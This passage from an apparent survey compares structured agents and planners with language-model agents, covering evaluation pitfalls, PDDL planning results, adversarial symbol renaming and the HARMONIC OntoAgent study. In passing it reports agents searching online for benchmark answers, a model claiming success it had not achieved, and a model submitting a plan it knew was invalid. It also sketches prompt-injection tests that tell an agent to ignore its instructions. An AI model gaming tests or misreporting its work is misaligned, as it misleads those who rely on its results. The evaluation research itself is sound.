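where μ is the average success, d is the rule that makes the decision and r is what the agent can do afterwards. The subscript 0 marks the old version and 1 the new one. The split can depend on the order of the changes. If the BDI controller without the tool reaches 70%, it adds 10 points when the team introduces it first but only 3 when the tool is already there. Running all four combinations shows this.

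Few studies provide enough information for such an analysis. Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons in which agents carried out tasks. Only 14 gave a margin of error for the difference, and the reviewers could confirm that r had stayed the same in only nine. The comparisons were not chosen at random, so these figures are not rates for the whole field. *Outcome Monitors*, one of the studies they examined, found that agents completed more tasks when a monitor warned them after a fault and supplied information for recovery. The study also included a good control, which moved the same number of warnings to other moments. This made no detectable difference (0.88 points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14). The detectable gain therefore came from the information in the warnings, although the interval is wide enough that timing could also have an effect of several points.

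A comparison is simpler when only one thing changes. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) inserts a language model into a single decision step of an existing simulation, so any new failures can be traced to that step.

The two agents also need the same budget. A hybrid that checks its output and tries again might call its model five times per request, while a plain agent calls it once. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared three elaborate agent designs with simple retries on a set of short programming problems. The simple agent called the same model up to five times, raising the temperature slightly each time, until the code passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best of the three elaborate designs, one of which cost over 50 times as much. The models date from 2024 and earlier, but a hybrid still has to beat a plain agent that gets the same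 number of attempts.

### Equal knowledge and equal effort

Suppose the BDI agent's programmers interview airline staff, learn that the 24 hours run from payment, not from reservation, and write this into a guard. The language-model agent has only the public policy, which doesn't mention this rule. The BDI agent performs better, but the language-model agent might have done as well if its prompt had included one more sentence stating the rule.

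An equal-knowledge design gives both agents the same facts, each in a form it can use. It also includes a run in which the language model lacks those facts, to show how much they matter. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*. They replaced OntoAgent with language models in the HARMONIC robot system and let the models fetch prose versions of OntoAgent's scripts. The agents' knowledge was still not entirely equal, because the models did not get OntoAgent's full world model. Writing the prose also took about as much effort and expertise as building the formal knowledge, so using a language model does not necessarily reduce the work of supplying knowledge.

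Another way to equalise knowledge is to take it all from one source. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a language model read a one-page description of a simulated coding task with 46 possible states and estimated the probability of each move's outcomes. A program then used those estimates to calculate the best move in each state. Tasks took an average of 29.94 minutes when the program chose the moves, compared with 32.96 when the model chose them itself, or 32.21 if it first reasoned about what each move would reveal. The program's probabilities came from the model, so the gap reflects how each made decisions. The list of states was supplied in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone could set up such a program for a messier task.

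The form of the knowledge can also matter. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in industrial equipment, replaces layers of structured knowledge with the same knowledge in another form. One condition removes the records of the incident the agent has to diagnose, because they could reveal the answer.

Agents should also observe the same things. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had language models manage a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks and compared them with a program that updates its probability estimates by Bayes' rule. Both received the same weekly reports, and neither could see the true condition of the port or the suppliers. However, the paper discloses that the program had the exact probabilities governing the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

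Engineering effort is hard to equalise. If a team spends six months on a structured agent's plan library and an afternoon on the prompt for the competing language-model agent, the result partly reflects that difference in effort. A better study would give specialists in each approach the same budget, or at least report how long each agent took to build.

### Who sets and marks the test

Programmers who write their own test tasks know what their agent can do. A team that writes 100 cancellation requests to test its BDI agent might leave out the case where one passenger wants to withdraw from a group booking, because nobody thought of that case when writing the agent's plans either.

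A similar problem can arise when a benchmark's tasks are public. WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks, mostly on copies of six websites. In 2024 STeP led with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP contained hand-written policies for WebArena's tasks. To open a user's profile, for instance, it added "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its address scheme. This suited STeP's purpose of combining policies for tasks known in advance, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar websites.

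Someone from neither team should therefore select the tasks, ideally from real requests, after both teams have stopped changing their agents. Kapoor and colleagues add that a broader claim must be tested on less familiar tasks. New requests to the same airline are enough to support a claim about handling that airline's cancellations, but a claim about customer service in general requires tests on businesses that neither team has seen. Kapoor and colleagues found that only one of eight benchmarks meant to cover a whole domain held back unseen tasks or planned to.

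The marking can also favour one side. Suppose the BDI agent checks insurance before cabin class, and the marker treats this order as the correct procedure. A language-model agent that correctly refuses the request but checks the cabin first would fail, while the BDI agent would score 100% by definition. In the HARMONIC comparison, OntoAgent's behaviour was the reference, so its perfect scores partly reflect the choice of standard. Marking by independent rules avoids this, especially if the markers don't know which agent they are judging. It also helps to use a reference that agents can outperform, as in STOCKTAKE, where language models did better than the reference program in 33 of 196 scored runs.

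Some tasks can disappear from the count. Suppose 100 requests arrive and the BDI agent has plans for 80 of them.

| Requests | BDI agent correct | Language-model agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 that the BDI agent covers | 76 (95%) | 74 (92.5%) |
| The other 20 | 0 (it halts) | 11 (55%) |
| All 100 | 76 (76%) | 85 (85%) |

A paper that reports only the first row shows a small advantage for structure, and one that reports only the last row shows a larger advantage for the language model. Readers need both rows, along with a count of how many of the language model's 15 errors were harmful actions, because halting may be a less serious failure than acting harmfully. Papers should also mention missing tasks, even if there are only a few. Kapoor and colleagues found that the evaluation of STeP had left out eight tasks. Deb and Krishnan dropped one of their 50 scenarios from the main score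 because the score was undefined for it, but they kept it in a separate count of how often each model beat a simple ordering rule.

### Faults and attacks that reach only one design

Suppose a tester adds spelling mistakes to 100 customer messages. The language-model agent loses six points. The BDI agent loses none, because it gets its goals from a web form and never reads the messages. Its advantage comes from the form, which the language-model agent could also have used. If the tester instead renames a database field that a written rule needs, the BDI agent can lose points while the language-model agent loses none.

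If the airline will use a form, immunity to spelling mistakes is worth having, and both agents should get the form. If customers will write freely, both agents should start from the raw message, so that errors in translating it into a goal count against the BDI agent. In either case, the tester should list which parts of each agent a fault can affect and include faults that each design is vulnerable to.

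The same problem is worse when testing resistance to attacks. Suppose a tester has 200 texts telling an agent to ignore its instructions and approve a refund. A BDI agent with no plan that responds to such text resists all 200. But an attacker who has read its plan library would instead look for a way to put a false value in the insurance field. Attacks written for one design are a poor test of another, so adaptive attacks are fairer to both. Each agent should face attackers who know how it works and have the same time and number of attempts. If these attackers find nothing, the result still holds only for attackers with roughly the same skill and resources.

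### Leaked answers, faulty tests and replaced models

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include the test. If an agent scores 90% on published airline tasks and 75% on new ones of equal difficulty, memorization may explain the 15-point gap. An agent with web access can also look up the answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) read the logs of their own test runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. They also excluded the results from one τ-bench harness after discovering that it contained leaked test data.

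Structured agents can also benefit from leaks, because a programmer who has seen the tasks can write a rule for each. The 2024 paper on agent benchmarks notes that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of them. Secret or freshly generated tasks guard against both kinds of leak. For example, STOCKTAKE generates its scenarios from random seeds, and planning researchers disguise the names of objects and actions in familiar puzzles.

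The benchmark may be flawed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The benchmark counts these tasks as solved if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. This inflates the score of any agent that halts when unsure. A BDI agent that handled half of the valid requests correctly and halted on everything else would score 69% (38% + 31%), although half of the customers with valid requests would get no help. Researchers can detect this problem by also testing an agent that does nothing.

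Wrong answer keys are common too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Some faults make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when real websites changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven.

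Language models also change faster than researchers can publish. Suppose a team runs its comparison in January and publishes in October, after the provider has replaced the model. Anyone can still run the BDI agent, but the paper compares it with a model that nobody uses any more. The model may even change during the experiment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers switch to a different model without notice and keep the same name. Researchers can reduce these problems by recording versions and dates, testing both agents over the same days, and publishing the tasks and harness so that others can repeat the test. Testing several generations of models also shows whether the gap between the agents is closing.

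### Three calculations

The first concerns what "loses less" means. Two agents face the same stress:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under normal conditions | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy under stress | 72% | 45% |
| Absolute loss | 18 points | 5 points |
| Relative loss | 20% | 10% |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 10, rising to 28 | 50, rising to 55 |

Agent A's performance drops more under stress by every measure, but it still performs far better under stress than the other agent. Princeton's airline leaderboard contained such a pair, and so does the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Robustness on GAIA*, which covers general assistant tasks. The agent ranked first for robustness on GAIA has an accuracy of only 37.8%, while the agent ranked fourth has an accuracy of 74.7%.

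Someone choosing an agent for these conditions should compare A's 72% with B's 45%. The size of each agent's loss becomes important if conditions may get worse. If each increase in stress lowered an agent's score by the same proportion as the first, A would score 90 × 0.8⁵ and B 50 × 0.9⁵ after five increases, both about 29.5%, and B would lead after any further increase. Real stress may not lower scores this regularly, which is a reason to test at several levels.

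An agent that completes 100 runs without failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. An airline that used this agent for 10,000 cancellations a month could therefore still face about 300 failures. It would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

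The same lack of data makes it hard to compare two good agents. If one agent fails twice in 100 runs and the other never fails in 100, the difference could easily be chance, because two failures split between equally reliable agents would both come from the same agent about half the time. The rule of three also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations the agent will meet, so applying it to ordinary test runs gives no upper bound on the failure rate under attack.

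The third calculation corrects for runs that are not independent. Oruganti and colleagues ran six models five times each under each condition and pooled the 30 trials in significance tests that treat trials as independent. But runs of the same model tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 30 trials carry about as much information as roughly seven independent ones (30 / 4.2). When no trial fails, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 10% to about 35%.

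Running the same models more times adds little evidence about language models in general. Twenty runs of each of the six models give 120 trials but an effective sample of only 7.4, whereas five runs of each of 24 models give the same number of trials and an effective sample of about 29. Extra runs are still useful for claims about those six models alone, because this sample-size correction does not apply to such claims.

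Tasks form clusters in the same way. All the HARMONIC trials used one maintenance scenario, so testing more models could not show how the result varies between scenarios. When a study has several tasks, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends variance component analysis, which separates the variation due to agents, to tasks and to particular combinations of the two. This analysis can show, for instance, that an agent's apparent advantage comes from a few tasks that suit it.

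### A checklist for claims of greater robustness

- Apart from the design, what differed between the agents: the model, the harness, the tools or the number of model calls?
- Did both agents have the same knowledge, and how much work went into each?
- Who chose the tasks, and could either agent or its programmers have seen them before?
- Who decided what counts as correct, and could the structured agent have failed by that standard?
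- How many tasks did each agent decline, and does the headline figure include them?
- Could the faults reach both agents, and did attackers adapt to each one?
- What would an agent that does nothing score?
- Which versions of the models took part, and when?
- Does "more robust" mean a smaller loss or a better result under stress?
- How many different models and tasks lie behind the number of runs, and how wide is the margin of error?

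## Planning tests against classical planners

Planning tests avoid several problems that make agents hard to compare. A tester can give a language model and a classical planner the same file, containing everything they need to know about the task, and check both plans with the same validator. But because the file is already written, these tests skip the step of describing a situation formally, where many hybrids fail.

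### A delivery problem in PDDL

Most planning tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and others defined for the first planning competition in 1998. A domain file defines the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions that change them. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one action from a delivery domain:

```
(:action load
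  :parameters (?parcel ?van ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?parcel ?place) (at ?van ?place))
  :effect (and (in ?parcel ?van) (not (at ?parcel ?place))))
```

The words with question marks are variables. A van can load a parcel only if both are at the same place. After loading, the parcel is in the van and no longer at that place.

A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a is applicable in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains all of the action's preconditions. Applying a then produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set of facts that it makes true.

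Suppose the parcel and the van are both at the depot, and the goal is to get the parcel to the shop. The plan "load, drive, unload" works. If the plan is instead to drive to the shop and then load the parcel, the second action fails because the van and the parcel are no longer in the same place. A validator such as VAL would reject the plan at that point.

Now suppose someone replaces every name with a random string:

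```
(:action qxf
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (zub ?a ?c) (zub ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (mek ?a ?b) (not (zub ?a ?c))))
```

A classical planner finds the same plan when the symbols are consistently renamed, because it only checks whether two symbols are identical. A language model has learned from a lot of text about vans and parcels, so it is likely to output "load, drive, unload" even if it makes little use of the preconditions. Researchers disguise the names to find out how much a model's performance depends on such associations.

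### From early failures to rough parity

Early language models did badly on these tests. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems with a validator, and a critical study of models' planning abilities. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) summarises the findings: the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the names were disguised. Later reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, did much better but remained unreliable on larger and disguised problems.

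In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave 93 problems in five domains to nine models from 2024 and early 2025, and to the planner Fast Downward with a ten-minute limit. Fast Downward solved 97.8% of the problems. The best two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. Each solved every block-stacking and elevator problem but only one of the 19 problems about tidying a house. Fast Downward solved 17 of those 19. When o1 planned the work of a robot bartender, its plans averaged 79 actions, of which only about 45 could run before one broke a rule.

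Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, set a harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks covered eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 45 tasks in each. Some involved rearranging up to 477 blocks, and LAMA, the baseline planner, found plans of up to 1,438 actions. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. LAMA had one processor core, 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

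GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204. In the study's newer results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. That lead is only about three percentage points, and a second attempt at every task could shrink or reverse it, so the result does not establish that Gemini is the better planner. But it does refute the broad claim that language models cannot plan by themselves.

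When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152 (26%), and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93 (41%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 245 to 231 (6%), which put it three tasks behind the best planner. So Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of these models, depended on familiar names much less than the other two.

### Where each side does better

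The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a floor | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes into place | 21 | 15 | 7 |
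| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall because of Childsnack and Spanner. Across the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 of 270 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. A different choice of domains could therefore have put either one clearly ahead.

Spanner illustrates why the two can differ so much. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there, and each spanner works only once. LAMA estimates its distance from the goal partly by ignoring what actions use up. By that estimate, one spanner is enough for all the nuts, so the estimate does little to steer the search toward collecting more, and the worker can't go back for them after reaching the gate. The solution, picking up every spanner on the way, is easy to state in words, and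 a model that produces this rule can apply it to a task of any size. Rovers has no such simple rule, because several vehicles must share many errands that depend on one another.

A model cannot recall a stored answer to a new task, but it may still recall a stored method. Blocksworld has been a standard example for decades, and a model might recognise it even under random names, because renaming does not change how its four actions fit together. A high score on disguised tasks is good evidence that a model can work from the rules, but it does not rule out help from memory.

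Chance also affects the scores for single domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random ones, and it did better with random names in four of the eight domains. Random names are unlikely to make planning easier, so differences of a few tasks within one domain mean little.

The comparison also leaves out hardware and cost. LAMA used a single core of an ordinary server processor, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents for each of the 720 standard and disguised tasks. An airline might pay that to rearrange a day's flights, but it would be expensive for a warehouse robot that replans every few seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced far more reasoning text on the disguised tasks it solved than on the standard ones, which added to the cost.

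These totals count any valid plan as a success, regardless of length. Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder. VAL can only confirm that a given plan works, while a classical planner built to find the shortest plan can prove that no shorter one exists. Language models can still write short plans. Goebel and Zips found that o3-mini solved all 20 block-stacking problems with an average of 18.5 actions. Fast Downward averaged 26.9, but they had set it up to find good plans, not necessarily the shortest. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that 83% of their models' successful plans were as short as possible, on tasks small enough for an exhaustive search to find the minimum.

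### What failure looks like

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and the best planner failed on 126. But a sound planner fails by running out of time or memory, which is easy to detect, while a language model can return a plan that looks complete but contains an impossible step. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the plan validator VAL discarded every such plan. An agent that used the same model without a validator would try to carry those plans out.

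Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues separate invalid plans from missing ones, which Corrêa and colleagues do not. They described 50 tasks in plain English, from five domains including hospital beds and computer servers, and checked the answers with hidden PDDL files. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted the tasks with six prompting methods. Of the failed plans for solvable tasks, 89% contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. In most of the other failures, every action was possible but the plan did not reach the goal. Only 1.3% of all outputs for these tasks were malformed. So nearly all of these models' failures were plausible but wrong plans, which an operator without a validator could easily miss.

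Newer models produce fewer invalid plans. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) had three small models plan sequences of tool calls, with one chance to repair a rejected plan. The plan was still invalid in 23% of turns for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. A search program that did the same job gave up in 11% of turns. The program also scored 9.8 points higher on tasks where the models had produced no invalid plans. Some of the models' valid plans contained extra steps or changed things in the wrong order. A validator that checks only preconditions and goals may accept such plans.

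Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested the same models without a validator to review the plan in advance. The models acted step by step in a simulator, where an impossible action ended the run. GPT-4o's best score fell from 77.5% to 40%, although this should have been no harder than writing a full plan. An agent could fetch the task description with four calls, work out the whole plan and then carry it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Impossible actions caused 84% of the failed runs. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic left the rate of impossible actions almost unchanged, and its rejections used up many of the agents' turns. Ending the run after one impossible action is strict, and an agent that received an error message instead might recover.

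Some tasks have no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck is missing. A planner that searches every reachable state can prove this, if it has enough time. The four models recognised only 32 of 360 such cases, and otherwise nearly always attempted a plan. They made the opposite mistake just once in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. The reasoning model o1 made it more often. Goebel and Zips report that o1 sometimes wrongly concluded that a solvable problem had no solution. A score that counts only solved tasks does not show either mistake.

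### Names chosen to mislead

Replacing an action's name with a random string hides what the action does but doesn't suggest anything false. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to choose more damaging names. The small model proposed a new name for every symbol, a program put these names into the task, and a target model tried to solve it. The small model received a reward when the target failed, and a little more when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. Another model read the target's failed reasoning and gave hints about which names had caused problems. Only the names changed, and a symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

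In one of the tasks, Unlock, an agent must cross a small grid, pick up a key and open a locked door. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-R1 solved when it planned alone, when it used a ReAct loop with feedback after each action, and when it translated the task into a formal problem and wrote code to solve it:

| Task and method | Original names | Random words | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
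| Unlock, alone | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Unlock, ReAct | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Unlock, formal translation | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Blocks World, alone | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Blocks World, ReAct | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Blocks World, formal translation | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The names also lowered the scores of models not used in the training. On Unlock, o4-mini fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when it planned alone, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.83 to 0.55.

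A solver ignores what names mean, but the language model must read the misleading names before it can write the problem for the solver. This may explain the failures in formal translation. If the model mistakes the fact "the agent is carrying the key" for "the agent is facing the key", the solver receives the wrong problem and may solve it correctly. Obadinma and Zhu do not trace these failures directly, so this explanation is an inference.

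The Unlock figure of 0.03 is also weaker evidence about solvers than the Blocks World result. Obadinma and Zhu had no formal solver for Unlock, so they gave the model's code a way to test whether a plan was correct. In Blocks World the method did have a solver, and its success still fell from 0.72 to 0.30.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked the models to guess a sensible name for each disguised symbol and retested them on tasks rewritten with those guesses. On a simple task of walking to a given object, o4-mini's success rose from 0.60 to 0.98. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.33 to 0.55 and o4-mini from 0.40 to 0.64, less than half of what each had lost. They did not report this test for Unlock. The models could evidently work out much of the meaning when asked for it separately, though they had failed to use it while planning. A harness could add this step, but the prompt here told the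 models that the names were corrupted, and an agent in ordinary use would not have that information.

A validator is still useful when a model's own reasoning exposes an error. In one failed run, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed that the first action of its plan was impossible under the rules, but the model submitted the plan anyway, with the comment that the action "may not be applicable".

Few users will encounter names optimised to confuse a model. Automatically generated identifiers are much more common in business software, and the random-words column resembles those more closely. In that column, DeepSeek-R1's success on Blocks World still fell from 0.89 to 0.56. All the target models date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss under random strings suggests that newer models may be more robust, but random strings are a milder test than misleading names.

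### Errors in translation

Outside benchmarks, there is often no PDDL file, and in many hybrids a language model has to write one. The file is often too incomplete for the planner to start. *OntoPlan* (2026) compared robot planning methods on 150 tasks. In one method, DELTA, a language model writes the planner's files. DELTA returned no plan on 84 tasks. In 61 of those, the file used undeclared objects, mostly rooms, doors and stairs, and in another 18 it left out facts about the starting state. None of the failures were caused by the planner's time limit. The study's own system, which uses a structured description of the building, failed to return a plan on only one task.

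*SokoBench* (2026) describes a worse kind of failure, one that is less visible than these. GPT-5 mini wrote PDDL files for a puzzle about pushing boxes. Some files contained syntax errors, which produced an error message. Others were well formed but described a different puzzle, so the planner returned a correct solution to the wrong problem. In many cases, the player moved in the right direction but stopped before pushing the box all the way to its target.

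Checking the plan against the original task catches some of these errors. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has a language model write the files, review the resulting plan and revise. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, this produced a usable plan for 89.6% of problems and an unusable one for 8.5%. Another model often missed faults in the plans it reviewed, and 29.2% of its plans were unusable. Some models kept trying the same invalid correction until they ran out of attempts. Invalid PDDL was a more common obstacle than failure to find a plan from a valid file.

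For recent models, whether translation is worth the risk depends on how well the model plans without it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models with and without a PDDL pipeline on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised. With the pipeline, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse on its own. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 91.6% with the pipeline and 76.6% without it. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, which left little room for the pipeline to improve its score.

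### The order of a domain file

Classical planners ignore names, but they can be similarly sensitive to the order in which a file lists conditions and actions. This order makes no logical difference. For example, "the parcel is here and the van is here" means the same as "the van is here and the parcel is here". But a search program has to try actions in some order. When several look equally promising, it may follow the order in the file, and a poor order can send it into a huge and useless part of the search.

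Howe and Dahlman measured the effect in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2002). They made ten versions of each problem from the 2000 planning competition by shuffling the actions and their preconditions, and gave them to 13 planners. Every planner solved some versions of a problem and failed on others. Such mixed results occurred on 3% to 4% of problems for the least sensitive planners and about 40% for the most sensitive. When the symbols were renamed, GPT-5 failed 26% of the tasks it had previously solved. These percentages measure different things, but planners of that era were not robust to every change that preserves a task's meaning.

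A Blocksworld file with just four actions can be arranged in about 1.7 trillion ways, according to *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested 12 planners from the 2014 competition on randomly ordered files and found that a good order can make a planner up to 25 times faster. Planners work under a time limit, so the order can determine whether they solve a task at all. The effect may be smaller in many current planners. *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning* (2026) tested five planners and found that order made little difference to energy use, except in planners built on a toolkit called LAPKT, where energy use varied up to fourfold. Adding unnecessary parameters to actions did more harm, raising energy use by factors of 2 to 12 and sometimes making the planner fail.

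Planners can also do better on the problems their developers used, much as language models can do better on familiar tests. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which domains they had worked with. Eight of nine planners solved a significantly larger share of the problems in those domains than of the rest. Excluding timeouts, one planner solved 85% of its development problems and 26% of the others. Developers may have started with easier problems, which would explain part of the gap.

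An unlucky order can make a sound planner slow or leave it without an answer, but it cannot make the planner return an invalid plan. To work around this, an operator can shuffle the file, run several copies of the planner at once and keep the first plan found. A language model can also make several attempts under different names, but the operator needs a validator to know which to keep.

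## Experiments that replace one decision-maker with another

A planning test ends once the agent has written a plan, but a working agent also has to notice what information it lacks, find it, act, and deal with the result. Researchers have studied these abilities by keeping a robot, a business or a game the same and changing only the part that makes the decisions. The results range from a clear win for the structured component to an exact tie, largely because the experiments gave the decision-makers different opportunities to make mistakes.

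### Six language models in OntoAgent's place

In the HARMONIC experiment of March 2026, a robot helps a mechanic, Daniel, to repair an overheating engine on a ship. OntoAgent does the job in four stages:

1. Daniel reports the problem. OntoAgent looks up the causes of overheating in its world model and replies that a pipe may be blocked or the thermostat may be broken, with equal weight on each.
2. It searches the engine's service log, which shows that the thermostat is too old.
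3. Daniel asks for a new one. The script for fetching things requires the part's identifying features, which OntoAgent doesn't have, so it asks Daniel for them.
4. It sends the robot to the storeroom, and the robot brings the part back.

Two commands can send the robot to the storeroom. With SEARCH, the robot looks around as it moves and stops by itself when it detects the part. With WAYPOINT, it follows a stored path, and the decision-maker has to watch the camera reports and tell it to stop. By the time a slow decision-maker has processed a report, the robot has driven past the part. OntoAgent's script records this difference, so OntoAgent uses SEARCH.

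Oruganti and colleagues then put six language models in OntoAgent's place: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model ran five times with only its own knowledge and five times with a tool that could fetch prose descriptions of OntoAgent's procedures, for a total of 60 trials, all at temperature zero.

| | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with access to the procedures |
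|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking what it needed to know | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the models' deficits are "architectural rather than knowledge-based". They reason that a model that can read the procedures cannot fail for lack of knowledge.

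Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best evidence for this. It fetched the diagnosis procedure in every trial where it could, and the procedure for finding objects in 80% of those trials, but it never followed either. The written preconditions were part of this model's input but did not constrain its actions.

GPT-5 Mini fits the argument less well because it never called the tool. It ran its five trials in the second condition without the procedures, so missing knowledge could still explain its failures. But it went from suggesting no causes from its own knowledge to suggesting seven per trial. Oruganti and colleagues credit the system prompt, but both conditions used the same basic prompt. Perhaps being shown that a diagnosis procedure existed was enough to change what the model did.

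The differences between models also count against an architectural explanation. All six ran in the same loop, but when given access to the procedures, two stopped inventing features of the part entirely and two others didn't improve at all. Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, improved most on every measure, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no improvement. If the loop alone caused the deficit, all six models should have kept it. It seems that the loop allows this failure and the model determines how often it happens.

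Oruganti and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same variation. Model size did not predict reliability, and they argue that nobody can certify a system for safety-critical work if its failures can't be predicted or bounded. That argument is sound and doesn't depend on the claim about architecture.

Knowledge explains most of the results for task completion. The most damaging mistake was choosing the wrong movement command, which the models did in 13 of the 30 trials without the procedures contained in OntoAgent's script and in 2 of the 30 with them. Completed tasks rose by the same number, from 14 to 25. No model recovered from a wrong choice. In seven of those 15 trials the robot went round in a loop, in four the model reported success without having found the part, in three it stalled, and in one it lost track of where it was.

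Acting before checking did much less damage in this scenario. With access to the procedures, the models acted too early in 18 of the 30 trials and completed the task in 25, so they did both in at least 13. Presumably they succeeded in those trials because the robot found a suitable thermostat anyway. On a ship with two similar thermostats in the storeroom, the same shortcut could lead the robot to bring back the wrong one. These trials are examples of corrupt success, which the completion rate alone doesn't distinguish from proper success.

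Some of the other measures also need careful interpretation. A model fails the diagnosis measure if it reads the service log before suggesting causes, although many mechanics would start with the log. The standard came from OntoAgent's own run, in which it suggested causes first. With access to the procedures, the models expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials, up from 43% without it, but they invented about as many facts, so cautious wording is poor evidence that a model has its facts right.

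The experiment used only one scenario, and five runs of a model at temperature zero are nearly repeats of each other. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. The experiment is good evidence that early-2026 models in a plain loop often skipped a check that OntoAgent always makes. It is much weaker evidence that language-model agents in general must skip it, partly because no condition included a harness that blocks movement until the part's features have been recorded. Oruganti and colleagues reply that such additions gradually rebuild a cognitive architecture, and ask whether the result would be any simpler than one designed for the purpose.

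### Robot faults that reach only one planner

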